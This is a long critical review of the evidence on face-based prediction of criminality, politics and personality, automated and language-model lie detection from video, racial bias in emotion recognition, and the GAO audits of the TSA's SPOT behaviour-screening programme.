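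Experiments on human judges have had the same problem. A team at Cornell University found that people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but the team had mixed mugshots with photographs of students on campus. A later Cornell study used pictures from a single source, and its participants still did slightly better than chance. This is the best evidence in this literature that the face carries some information about convictions. The researcher thought participants had probably based many of their judgements on context outside the face, and warned against using the results in criminal justice.

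Bowyer and colleagues describe how to test such software convincingly. Researchers could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or crop pairs of similar-looking people from the same group photograph. An independent body would keep the test pictures secret and limit the number of attempts, so that nobody could adjust a program until it happened to pass.

### The Harrisburg announcement

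In 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The university meant it to help police prevent crime. Hao reported in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* that the paper, *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*, was due to appear in a book published by Springer Nature.

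On 23 June more than 1,000 researchers, including computer scientists, sociologists and historians, released a letter condemning the paper and arguing that nobody can predict criminality without racial bias. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* (2020), Springer Nature then confirmed that it would not publish the work. The university had already taken down its press release at the request of the faculty members involved, and said they were updating the paper to address the concerns. As a result, others had no published method with which to check the 80% figure.

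### What a criminal record measures

The labels would still be unreliable with better photographs. A mugshot records an arrest, and some people who are arrested have done nothing wrong. Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. both have mugshots. A conviction is better evidence, but about 95% of American convictions rest on plea deals, and 15% of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty. The group labelled innocent may also include offenders who were never caught. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating court convictions as ground truth had been "a serious oversight".

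Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no correct label exists. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he has thought of crime, while he is planning one, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. Labelling him a criminal from the first photograph assumes that some people are born criminals, while starting at the second or third assumes that planning or committing a crime changes the face. A recreational marijuana user would also need two labels in some American states, which have decriminalised the drug while federal law still forbids it.

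This is a strong argument against software that claims to find criminals in general. It is weaker against the more modest claim that people with certain faces are more likely to be convicted, because that statistical association doesn't require a face to change at the moment of the crime. But these people might be convicted more often because of how judges and jurors react to them.

Wilson and Rule (2015), in *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, looked for such a reaction in sentencing. They used photographs of 742 convicted murderers in Florida, some sentenced to death and others to life in prison. Volunteers who knew nothing about the people pictured each rated how trustworthy about 100 of the faces looked, as Rule explains in the University of Toronto's *Professor Nicholas Rule of U of T's Social Perception & Cognition Lab*. The murderers who looked less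 trustworthy were more likely to have received the death penalty.

To test whether the worst murderers really do look less trustworthy, Wilson and Rule repeated the exercise with people who had been sentenced to death or life imprisonment and later exonerated. The link between looks and sentence appeared again, even though these people had not committed the crimes. The two psychologists concluded, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*, that the effect came from bias, not from vicious criminals "advertising their malice through their faces".

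*Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions are Associated with Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2016) reports a further experiment that supports this. Participants saw photographs of people who were not criminals but whom they believed to be murderers, and the apparent trustworthiness of those people influenced the sentences participants proposed.

The finding that untrustworthy-looking defendants receive harsher sentences in real cases is now in doubt. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried to reproduce it with the original photographs, with several photographs of each person, and with a larger group of people. All three attempts gave it little support. Kramer and Gardner also found that ratings depended significantly on which picture of a person the volunteers saw, and concluded that facial trustworthiness has no real influence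 on sentences in serious cases. Barrett's review had reported the original finding before their paper appeared at the end of 2019.

Even the original result concerned only the punishment of people already convicted, so it could not show that looks affect verdicts. Calling Bullshit cites other research, mostly from the United States, in which juries convicted unattractive defendants more often. If courts convict people partly for their looks, software trained on court records will learn that bias, and the stronger the bias, the better the software will score when researchers test it against the same records.

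### The best evidence for a signal

Researchers have had more success with traits that people can report about themselves. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, analysed profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. Most used a dating website and the rest used Facebook. He used existing face recognition software to turn each face into a list of 2,048 numbers, then trained a simple model to predict political orientation from those numbers.

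Given photographs of one liberal and one conservative, the model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time. Human judges manage about 55%, and a 100-item personality questionnaire reached 66%. The model still scored 69% when both people were of the same age, sex and ethnicity. It also worked on people from a different country or website than those it was trained on, so it had not just learned features peculiar to photographs from one source, as the criminality programs may have done.

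The task was easier than judging a passer-by, because the dating sample excluded about half of all users, those who were centrists or gave no clear answer. People had also chosen their own pictures, and liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look more surprised and less disgusted. Head position, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 59% accuracy, so they do not explain the whole result, but Kosinski allowed that better measures of such temporary features might. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a later study, pointed out that nobody had yet mapped which parts of the pictures the programs used.

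Kosinski and other researchers then removed most of those cues. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023), they photographed 591 people in a laboratory and standardised expression, head position and self-presentation. After they controlled for age, sex and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated with the participants' political scores at 0.22, and human raters' predictions at 0.21. A model built from the laboratory photographs also predicted the politics of 3,401 politicians from ordinary photographs, with a correlation of about 0.13.

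This study is the strongest case that a still face contains some information about a person's views. Its photographs were controlled, unlike those in the criminality studies, and the result held weakly for a separate group of people. But a sample of 591 is small for such work, and the correlation doesn't show whether biology, upbringing or other people's reactions produced it.

Personality is closer to what an employer or a police force might want to know. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate five standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from photographs of 96,909 graduates of American business schools. Men in the fifth with the most favourable estimated personalities earned 8.4% more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%.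 The gaps shrank to 4.3% and 4.7% after the economists allowed for attractiveness, race, age, business school and features of the photograph. The salaries were also estimates, which a data company had modelled from details such as employer, position and location.

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report in the new version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and earn more when their traits and occupation match. They also warn that employers' growing use of face-based screening raises ethical concerns.

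Their software builds on *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, by Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked for companies in the field. Kachur and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs and questionnaires from 12,447 volunteers. The average correlation between predicted and self-reported traits was 0.243. When comparing two people, the networks correctly identified which one scored higher on a trait 58% of the time. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a critique of this research, objects to treating such accuracy as evidence that face and personality share a biological cause. The volunteers had picked their own photographs, and Kachur and colleagues accept that lighting, hairstyle or the angle of the head may carry part of the information.

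Another possible explanation for the link with pay is that employers see faces too. In Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game*, Todorov notes that competent-looking chief executives are paid more but are not necessarily better at the job. Software that predicts salaries may therefore partly predict how other people respond to a face, just as software trained on convictions might predict how courts respond to one.

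### From a correlation to a suspect

Even if all these results are sound, an officer cannot use a weak signal the way Guenzel and colleagues did. They could learn something from it by averaging over tens of thousands of people, although the vast majority of the variation in careers remained unexplained. An officer has only one person to judge, as with facial expressions.

With a correlation of r, the typical error in the best guess about an individual is √(1 − r²) times what it would be without the photograph. For the laboratory figure of 0.22, that is about 0.976, so seeing the face reduces the typical error by roughly 2.4%.

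Nobody has shown that software can measure dishonesty as well as the laboratory software measured politics. If it could, and police used it to flag the tenth of the population with the most dishonest-looking faces, about 18 of every 100 people flagged would belong to the most dishonest tenth, assuming that both the scores and dishonesty follow a bell curve. Picking people at random would find 10. The software would be wrong about the other 82 people flagged, and it would also miss 82% of that tenth. If the police wanted only the most dishonest 1%, two or three of every 100 people flagged would belong to that group.

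A human reviewer looking at the same photograph would probably add little, because the human raters in the laboratory did no better than the software on the same faces.

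## Tests of software that detects lying or emotion from video

A photograph taken on another day cannot show whether a person is lying now, so lie-detection researchers use video, which lets software follow the person's face as they make a statement. Lying is also better defined than criminality, because a particular statement is either a lie or not, and it is sometimes possible to find out which.

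### From video to score

Most of these programs work in stages. In *SVC 2025*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a typical one that they gave to teams in a lie-detection contest as a starting point. Software extracts the face from each frame of the video. A program called OpenFace then estimates where the eyes are looking and how strongly each facial muscle group is contracting, a job that trained people used to do by eye. One neural network adds estimates of emotion, and another extracts its own features from the pixels. The software also converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is over time.

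A single blink is not informative, so the software condenses this stream of measurements. In *Deception Detection in Videos*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) cut each video into four-second pieces, scored each for movements such as a frown or head turn, and averaged the scores over the whole video. A classifier then learns from labelled clips which patterns go with "lie" and which with "truth". It gives each new clip a number between 0 and 1, and the contest counted 0.5 or more as a lie.

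At best, the software's score is the probability of lying for people like those in the training clips, about half of which are usually lies. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of lying for those people, it would mean a chance of only about 0.4% in a crowd where one person in 1,000 was lying.

### The courtroom clips

Much of this research relies on one small collection of videos, described in *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015). It contains 121 clips of defendants and witnesses from public recordings, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. The clips show 56 speakers and last 28 seconds on average. The researchers assembled it because they wanted lies that mattered to the people telling them, which laboratory experiments rarely provide.

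The researchers had no direct way to know who was lying, so they relied on case outcomes and police investigations. When a court found a defendant guilty, they took examples of lies from the defendant and of truthful statements from witnesses in the same trial. Some suspects supplied both, because their denials of the crime counted as lies and their answers about facts that police had confirmed counted as true. Testimony in favour of a guilty suspect counted as a lie. Statements by exonerees, people cleared after a wrongful conviction, counted as true.

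A verdict is evidence about who committed the crime, but it doesn't establish whether each half-minute of testimony was honest. A witness who supports a guilty man may be mistaken rather than lying. A wrongly convicted defendant's denial would count as a lie until he was exonerated, and as the truth afterwards, although the recording would be the same. Software trained on verdicts, like software trained on conviction records, may also learn what jurors distrust.

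People did most of the measuring in this first study. Two annotators watched the clips and chose the dominant behaviour in each of nine categories, such as gaze, eyebrows and hand movements. They agreed about 75% of the time on the 56 clips they both coded. A simple classifier that combined these codes with the speakers' words was right about 75.2% of the time, compared with 50.4% for always giving the more common answer. A different classifier reached 76.0% using facial displays alone, but its accuracy fell to 50.4% when it used all the features.

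A sample of 121 clips is too small to give stable results. An accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way even if all the clips were independent, and clips of the same speaker are not. The truth-tellers blinked and shook their heads more than the liars did, which is not what most people expect.

Three people who judged the same clips were right 54% to 60% of the time with sound and 45% to 48% without it. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues concluded that their system outperformed humans. However, the software had an advantage because it had learned from labelled clips in the same collection and the human judges had not.

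Later teams reported accuracies as high as 99% on these clips, according to Mambreyan and Punskaya in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*. High scores are also common in the wider field. *Deception detection with machine learning*, a review that also covers text and voice, found that studies reported performance from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%.

### Recognising the speaker instead of the lie

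Pérez-Rosas and colleagues tested their classifiers on each clip after training them on the other 120. The collection had only 56 speakers, so the training clips often included the person being tested.

If a defendant appears in six clips, all labelled as lies, and the software trains on five of them, it can learn to associate the defendant's face, the courtroom and the lighting with the label "lie". It can then label the sixth clip correctly without having learned anything about lying. The same can happen with hand-coded gestures if the defendant habitually frowns. Researchers call this identity leakage, because information about the speakers' identities passes from the training clips to the test.

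Wu and colleagues noticed that the same person's clips were often all truthful or all deceptive, so software could appear to detect lies when it was only recognising people. They therefore put all of each person's clips in either the training set or the test set. On 104 of the clips, their software still scored 0.877 on a measure that is roughly the share of flagged clips that were deceptive, averaged over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.52, so recognising people cannot fully explain good results on these clips.

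The sex of the speaker may explain some of the rest. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, counted 76 clips of women, of which 64.5% were lies, and 45 of men, of which 26.7% were. Answering "lie" for every woman and "truth" for every man would be right for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. Testing the software only on speakers who weren't in its training data doesn't remove this shortcut, because the software can still use a new speaker's sex.

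Mambreyan tested the shortcut by training classifiers to recognise sex and then counting every "female" as a lie and every "male" as the truth. Using hand-coded facial expressions, these classifiers were right about lying 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 72% to 78% for classifiers trained on the real lie labels. With automatic measurements of movement, Mambreyan and Punskaya found that the sex-based method was more accurate than training on lie labels (64.6% against 57.4%), although it did worse on a measure that covers all thresholds. On a data set without the sex bias, they found that leading techniques did no better than chance.

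Mambreyan concluded that there is no evidence that AI lie detection works. His own courtroom results are less clear-cut, because with hand-coded expressions the classifiers trained to detect lies beat the sex-based ones by 9 to 16 percentage points. Something other than sex was helping them, which may have been real signs of lying or the source of the recordings. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues took the exonerees' statements, all labelled true, from the website of the Innocence Project, which campaigns for wrongly convicted people. As with the mugshots in the criminality studies, a classifier could tell the two labels apart by source rather than honesty.

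### New people and new places

Other researchers have since built larger video collections in which it is clearer who was lying, but the speakers have less to lose. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones.

| Data set | People | Clips | Lies | What the speakers were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trials | 56 | 121 | 61 | Testifying or making statements about a crime |
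| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 325 | 162 | Describing pictures, truthfully or not as they chose |
| MU3D | 80 | 320 | 160 | Describing people they liked or disliked |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 | 862 | Playing a game on an American talk show |
| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 | 899 | Playing a game on a British comedy show |

The proportion of lies in a dataset affects how to interpret a program's accuracy. In Box of Lies, a program that always answered "lie" would be right 82% of the time. MU3D has the most careful design because each speaker tells two truths and two lies, so recognising the speaker or the speaker's sex doesn't help the software.

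If software has learned signs of lying that people generally show, it should work on a collection of videos it was not trained on. Lin and colleagues call performance on this test generally unsatisfactory, and attribute this to differences between collections that are hard to overcome.

In their contest, 21 teams worked on this problem, training their software on the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D. The best team reached 62.4%. At the second contest, in 2026, the winner reached 71.35% and the next two teams about 57%.

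The second-placed team in 2026 did poorly at finding liars, despite its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also report its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged clips that are lies. A perfect detector would score 100, and this team scored 7.69. By the organisers' definitions, the accuracy and F1 score together imply that the software correctly identified fewer than two lies for every 100 clips. Nearly all its correct answers were on truthful clips, and calling everyone truthful would have given about the same accuracy.

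The winner's result is much better, with an F1 score of 63.9. The team converted measurements of the face into written descriptions, such as whether a muscle was "clearly active", and gave them to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The model wrote an analysis of the behaviour and rated the speaker for mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed emotion. The team reasoned that when training data are scarce, a network that has to learn what each muscle movement signifies is likely to learn quirks of the training clips instead. That is plausible, and the lead of almost 14 percentage points over the runner-up is large enough to justify testing the method on other collections. However, this is one result from one contest, whose data came largely from games and laboratory tasks.

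### Language models as judges

Some language models also accept sound and video, so a user can ask one whether the person on screen is lying. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested two such models in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Given only the video and no examples to learn from, the models were right 51% to 52% of the time on the courtroom clips and about 50% on MU3D. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's scores on MU3D were exactly what it would have got by giving every clip the same answer. Further training on labelled clips raised the other model's accuracy (Qwen2-VL) to 58% on the courtroom clips and 52% on MU3D.

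Miah and colleagues trained an older kind of neural network on the same videos. It reached 82% on the courtroom clips but only 54% on MU3D. They attribute the difference to the lies in MU3D being scripted, which lets speakers hide the signs of lying. Another possible reason is leakage, where the network recognises people or settings from its training clips instead of detecting lies. The researchers divided the clips so that each part had a similar mix of lies and truths, but this does not by itself keep all of one person's clips in the same part, and the image features could capture clothes and background as well as expression. Such clues do not help in MU3D. If scripting is the reason, the method has a different weakness, because a smuggler can also prepare what to say.

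The speakers' words were more useful than their faces on MU3D. A language model trained on the transcripts reached 68%, which agrees with the psychological evidence that what liars say is more revealing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given transcripts and a few labelled examples, scored 80% on the courtroom set but only 56% on MU3D. It may have had an unfair advantage on the courtroom set because some of the trials were famous. One sample transcript is a man's statement about the disappearance of a woman called Laci, from a widely reported American murder case. If GPT-4o's training data included coverage of the case, it could have labelled the statement using the verdict instead of the testimony.

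Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. They gave the model different personas, or invented identities, and varied the recordings' subject, length and share of lies. Higley (2025), in Michigan State University's *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, counts more than 19,000 AI participants. All of these participants were the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 19,000 people would be.

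The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends. It was biased towards classifying these statements as true, and did so for 71.7% of them. In interrogations about cheating, it had the opposite bias and classified more than three quarters of the interviewees as lying.

For one of the studies, Higley reports that the model was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. The first figure is misleading on its own because the model also labelled 80.5% of the honest speakers as liars. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be about 53%.

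If this model screened 1,000 people, 50 of whom were lying, it would flag about 43 liars and 765 honest people. About 5.3% of those flagged would be liars, compared with 5% of everyone screened, so the flag would be almost useless to an officer. The model improves the odds that a flag is correct by a factor of about 1.07, compared with a factor of nine for the reviewer in the earlier street example, who cleared nine innocent people in ten.

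Markowitz and Levine also tested it on interviews that human judges assess correctly more than 70% of the time, with lies kept at their natural rate. Accuracy fell to 15.9%. When most people are honest, overall accuracy depends mainly on how often a judge believes honest people, so a judge that suspects nearly everybody will do very badly.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and the models in Miah's study date from 2024, and the companies have since released far more capable ones. The researchers limit their warning to "certain large language models". Newer models may well analyse transcripts better or detect more contradictions. But they could do well on silent video only if faces showed signs of lying, and psychological research has found that behavioural cues to lying are weak.

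### Unequal scores for Black and white faces

Many of these systems use emotion scores to judge whether someone is lying, so an error in reading emotion can lead to a wrong accusation. These errors can also affect one group more than others. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on the official photographs of 400 NBA basketball players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. Official portraits make a fairly good test because they are all taken for the same purpose.

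In *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, Rhue reports that, on average, Face++ scored Black basketball players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. For example, she compares two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ recognised both smiles but gave Collison an anger score nearly as high as his happiness score and far higher than Hayward's anger score.

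Rhue compared players with similar smiles, in case the Black players had smiled less, and both services were still more likely to give the Black players the negative emotion. Face++ scored Black players as angrier however much they smiled. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. Most people walking past a security camera are not smiling broadly, so a bias that appears only with ambiguous faces could still affect many of them.

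The study shows that the services scored similar smiles differently according to race, but it cannot establish which scores were correct because nobody recorded what the players felt. If a security system flagged everyone above a fixed anger score, innocent Black people would be stopped more often than innocent white people with similar smiles.

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) criticises earlier work, including Rhue's, for comparing only two racial groups, and calls her test set small. Its own audit used FairFace, a large collection of faces with more detailed race labels, to test two recent research models trained on the public emotion data sets AffectNet and RAF-DB. It did not retest the commercial services. Rhue's figures are evidence about two products in 2018, so a buyer today would need the same comparison for the product they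 are considering.

### What a convincing test would need

Developers still propose systems for police use. In *Deep learning approach to process criminality with gesture analysis*, Tripathy, Pathak and colleagues (2026) propose "real-time crime prediction" from gestures, micro-expressions and voice. In the abstract, they promise timely alerts but give no error rates. A European project, iBorderCtrl, tested automated lie detection in trials with travellers.

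A convincing test would use recordings of people and places that were not used to develop the software. Liars and truth-tellers would be matched on sex, race, setting and camera, or each person would both lie and tell the truth, as in MU3D. The developers would finalize the software and its threshold before seeing the results, then report sensitivity and specificity separately, both overall and for each racial group.

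It is hard to study lies told under high stakes and also know reliably who lied. In the laboratory, researchers know who lied because they set the task, but the speakers have little to lose. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021) describes a game in which players won $10 if others believed their truths and $20 if others believed their lies. A defendant on trial for murder has a strong motive to lie convincingly, but researchers seldom have proof that he did. Interviews about real cheating fall between these cases, because an experimenter can secretly record who cheated and the cheats have something to hide.

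Investigators could test the software at a checkpoint by having it score every traveller and having officers search a random sample, including people with low scores. If officers searched only flagged travellers, investigators would not learn how many smugglers the software had missed. The officers would not see the scores, because they might then search flagged travellers more thoroughly.

Testing the software at a checkpoint is difficult because it requires so many searches. If one traveller in 1,000 were smuggling, investigators would have to search about 100,000 people to find 100 smugglers. They could search fewer people by measuring sensitivity and specificity in a group with many more offenders, then calculating the hit rate for the real proportion of offenders. This works only if the people in the test behave like those at the checkpoint.

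The same calculation can be applied to the best contest result, the 2026 winner's accuracy of 71.35%. Suppose the software were that accurate at a border, for both liars and honest people. Among 100,000 travellers, ten of whom were lying, it would flag about seven liars and 28,600 honest people, or roughly 4,000 honest people for every liar.

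## Results of suspicion screening at airports, borders and exams

The United States has tested suspicion screening on a far larger scale than any laboratory, using human observers instead of software. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Trained officers watched passengers at checkpoints for signs of stress, fear and deception, and picked some of them out for a search. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007.

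The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT several times. Its *Aviation Security* (2010) found that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide without first establishing a scientific basis for it. *Aviation Security* (2013) recommended limiting SPOT's funding until TSA could provide such evidence, and *Aviation Security* (2017) checked the sources behind a revised list of signs. The audits are relevant to software that looks for nervous or deceptive behaviour because it relies on the same link between behaviour and intent, and because SPOT kept records of what happened to the people it flagged. They can't measure the accuracy of any particular program.

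### From a score to a search

Officers worked in pairs and had about 30 seconds to assess each passenger, according to GAO (2010). They walked along the queue, chatted to people and compared them with what was normal for that checkpoint. They had memorised a list of signs, each worth points, and added up the points in their heads. If both agreed that a passenger's score was above a set total, they sent the passenger for a search, even if they had noticed different signs. New officers had four days of classroom training and three days of practice on the job.

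The points total was SPOT's equivalent of a flag. During the search, which took 13 minutes on average, the officers went through the passenger's belongings, checked travel documents, asked questions and kept watching for more signs. A higher score, or a discovery such as a false passport, led them to call the police, who could check the passenger's name against a criminal database and make an arrest. The officers who flagged a passenger therefore also did the first review, partly by looking for more of the same cues. Only the belongings, the documents and the database could provide independent information.

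TSA cited Paul Ekman's work, among other research, in support of its signs, and used professional judgement to set the points. Ekman reviewed the scoring system and watched the programme in operation. He told GAO it was unclear whether the signs and points could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research to validate them there. He also wanted to know how long officers could watch a crowd before tiredness made them less effective. In 2009 TSA began adding a three-day course on micro-expressions nationwide. Jordan and colleagues later tested this kind of training and found that it did not help people spot liars.

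### Who the officers caught

Very few searches led to an arrest. The table combines figures from the 2010 and 2013 audits, with percentages of all passengers searched.

| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers searched after a SPOT flag | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 (9.3%) | about 8,700 (14%) |
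| Arrested | 1,083 (0.7%) | 365 (0.6%) |

Even the arrests were mostly for matters other than aviation security. In the earlier period, police arrested 427 people for being in the country illegally, 209 on outstanding warrants, 166 for carrying fraudulent documents and 125 for possessing suspected drugs. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases, and SPOT officials told GAO they did not know whether the programme had ever led to a terrorist's arrest.

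An arrest is also weak evidence that the behavioural signs worked. One of the successes TSA cited was a passenger in Portland, Oregon, who was wanted for failing to appear in court on a theft charge. Police found the warrant by checking a database, which would have shown it whatever the reason for the stop. Checking 150,000 passengers chosen at random would also turn up some warrants, so the arrests are evidence for SPOT only if random checks would have produced fewer.

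The absence of terrorists from the arrest figures does not prove that SPOT failed, because terrorists are so rare that even a good method might catch none in several years. GAO therefore looked for people the officers might have missed. It identified 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots who had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times in all. One flew from Minneapolis to join militants in Somalia. Another left Newark for training in Pakistan and later pleaded guilty to supporting Al-Qaeda.

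These journeys cannot be used to calculate SPOT's sensitivity, because GAO did not establish whether officers had observed the travellers. A man on his way to a training camp with nothing illegal in his bag may also have little to fear at a checkpoint. GAO suggested using checkpoint video to study how these travellers had behaved. According to GAO, TSA reported in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras and that the pictures were not good enough for studying behaviour.

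### The comparison with random searches

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to test whether SPOT was better than random selection. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers searched 23,265 passengers because of their SPOT scores and 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. Passengers counted as high-risk if they had fraudulent documents, were carrying a serious prohibited or illegal item, or were arrested. According to the study's April 2011 report, SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes was measured.

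This appeared to be the best evidence for SPOT, but a method with an advantage of that size could still have a very low hit rate. If one passenger in 10,000 were high-risk, a method that made each search 52 times as likely to find one would be right about once in every 190 searches.

GAO found that the comparison was unfair in several ways. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, and may have searched them less thoroughly because they expected to find nothing. The contractor had trained the officers to treat all passengers alike but could not fully control what they did. One member of the department's expert panel suggested having some officers select the passengers and others search them.

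The scoring system also gave the two groups different chances of being referred to the police. Suppose that four points led to a search and six to a police referral. A passenger whom officers had flagged would start the search with at least four points and need at most two more, while a randomly selected passenger might start with none and need all six. Since nobody could be arrested without a referral, the rules would have produced more arrests in the SPOT group even if both groups had behaved identically during the search.

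The arrests fit this explanation. Everyone arrested in the random group had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most people arrested in the SPOT group had neither, and police held them for reasons such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct. The difference in points is a less convincing explanation for the fraudulent documents, because officers could find those without calling the police. For that result, the more serious fault is that the officers knew who was in which group.

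Timing may also have distorted the results, because the mix of travellers changes over the year. TSA added 18 airports more than seven months into the study because it was not collecting enough random cases. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches.

The random group was also not random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and searched the seventh passenger. Some airports left out types of passenger whom local officials thought it unreasonable to search. Leaving out these passengers, who were probably low-risk, may have made SPOT look less effective by making the random group look more dangerous. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check the procedure, and reached nine of those in the last two months, too late to correct most of the data.

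The department designed this comparison to find out whether SPOT was effective, but GAO concluded that the study could not establish this. The study's faults do not show that SPOT was no better than chance, but after several years and hundreds of millions of dollars, TSA still had no sound answer.

### The signs themselves

A second part of the department's study used records of 247,630 searches from 2006 to 2010 to look for signs associated with high-risk outcomes. It reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with them. When GAO repeated the analysis on the full set of records, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers not found to be high-risk. Some signs could belong to both groups because the study used several outcomes.

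The 20 negative results reflect badly on the programme, but they do not prove that those signs indicate innocence. Everyone in the records had already scored enough points to be searched. A passenger who showed one of these signs may have needed fewer of the more telling signs to reach that score, so a sign that was uninformative across all passengers could look like evidence of innocence among those searched. The records were also unreliable. For example, the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger, although officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related conditions. GAO therefore held that the data could neither support nor rule out the use of the signs.

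Officers did not apply the signs consistently. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, the number of passengers each officer sent for a search ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. At least 76 officers were not associated with any referrals in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else GAO tested. TSA pointed out that airports have different passengers and airlines, which is a reasonable explanation for part of the variation. However, 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently, and TSA had not tested whether two officers watching the same passenger would agree.

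If the signs are vague, officers may fall back on a passenger's appearance. GAO describes a 2010 study that tested for this in a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers had selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the original difference was "more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour. The sample was small, but the American study lacked this second comparison.

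SPOT also drew complaints of profiling. Investigators found that a manager at Newark had directed officers to profile passengers on a limited basis, and TSA fired the manager. In Boston, the department's inspector general found no indication that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". Five of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said profiling was happening at their airports, and the other 20 said they had not witnessed it. GAO could not test these claims against the referral records because the database had no field for a passenger's race.

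### The department's defence

TSA told GAO in 2010 that it had introduced SPOT to reduce the threat from people with hostile intent, and that Congress had encouraged the use of behaviour recognition. It said it had not wanted to wait for full scientific validation while other security measures might miss threats. It added that no other large behaviour-based screening programme had been rigorously validated. These are fair reasons to run a trial, but weaker reasons to hire 3,000 officers before the trial has produced a result.

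When GAO recommended limiting the funding in 2013, DHS objected that most research on lying had little to do with airports. The objection has some merit, because much of the research GAO relied on came from laboratories. GAO replied that the analyses it had reviewed also covered high-stakes situations, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. But even if the laboratory results do not apply to airports, DHS still needed evidence from airports. It cited unpublished research that it said supported SPOT, but National Research Council officials had already warned, in the 2010 audit, against relying on work that had not been peer reviewed.

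The department also complained that GAO had left out research on what liars say, where psychologists have found the more useful cues. GAO answered that officers talked to passengers after selecting them, so the selection could not have been based on those conversations. This is not entirely convincing, because GAO itself describes SPOT officers chatting to people in the queue as well. GAO made a stronger point when it said that the interviews were casual and voluntary, so officers did not collect answers systematically.

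Another part of the defence was that SPOT looked only for simple emotions such as fear or stress, and sent people who showed them for closer screening, without trying to identify liars or terrorists. That would make the programme's claim about emotion easier to defend, but TSA's own strategic plan said that behaviour detection must be dedicated to finding people with "the intent to do harm". The defence also leaves out whether fear indicates such intent, which is the question that matters for security.

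DHS argued that SPOT was one of several layers of security and that removing it might weaken the rest. An extra layer can be worth having even if it misses most attackers, provided it catches or deters some whom the other layers would miss. TSA had not measured whether SPOT did this. In a later audit, GAO reported that TSA had data on the effectiveness of checkpoint screening, passenger prescreening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for behaviour detection.

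### The revised list and what became of SPOT

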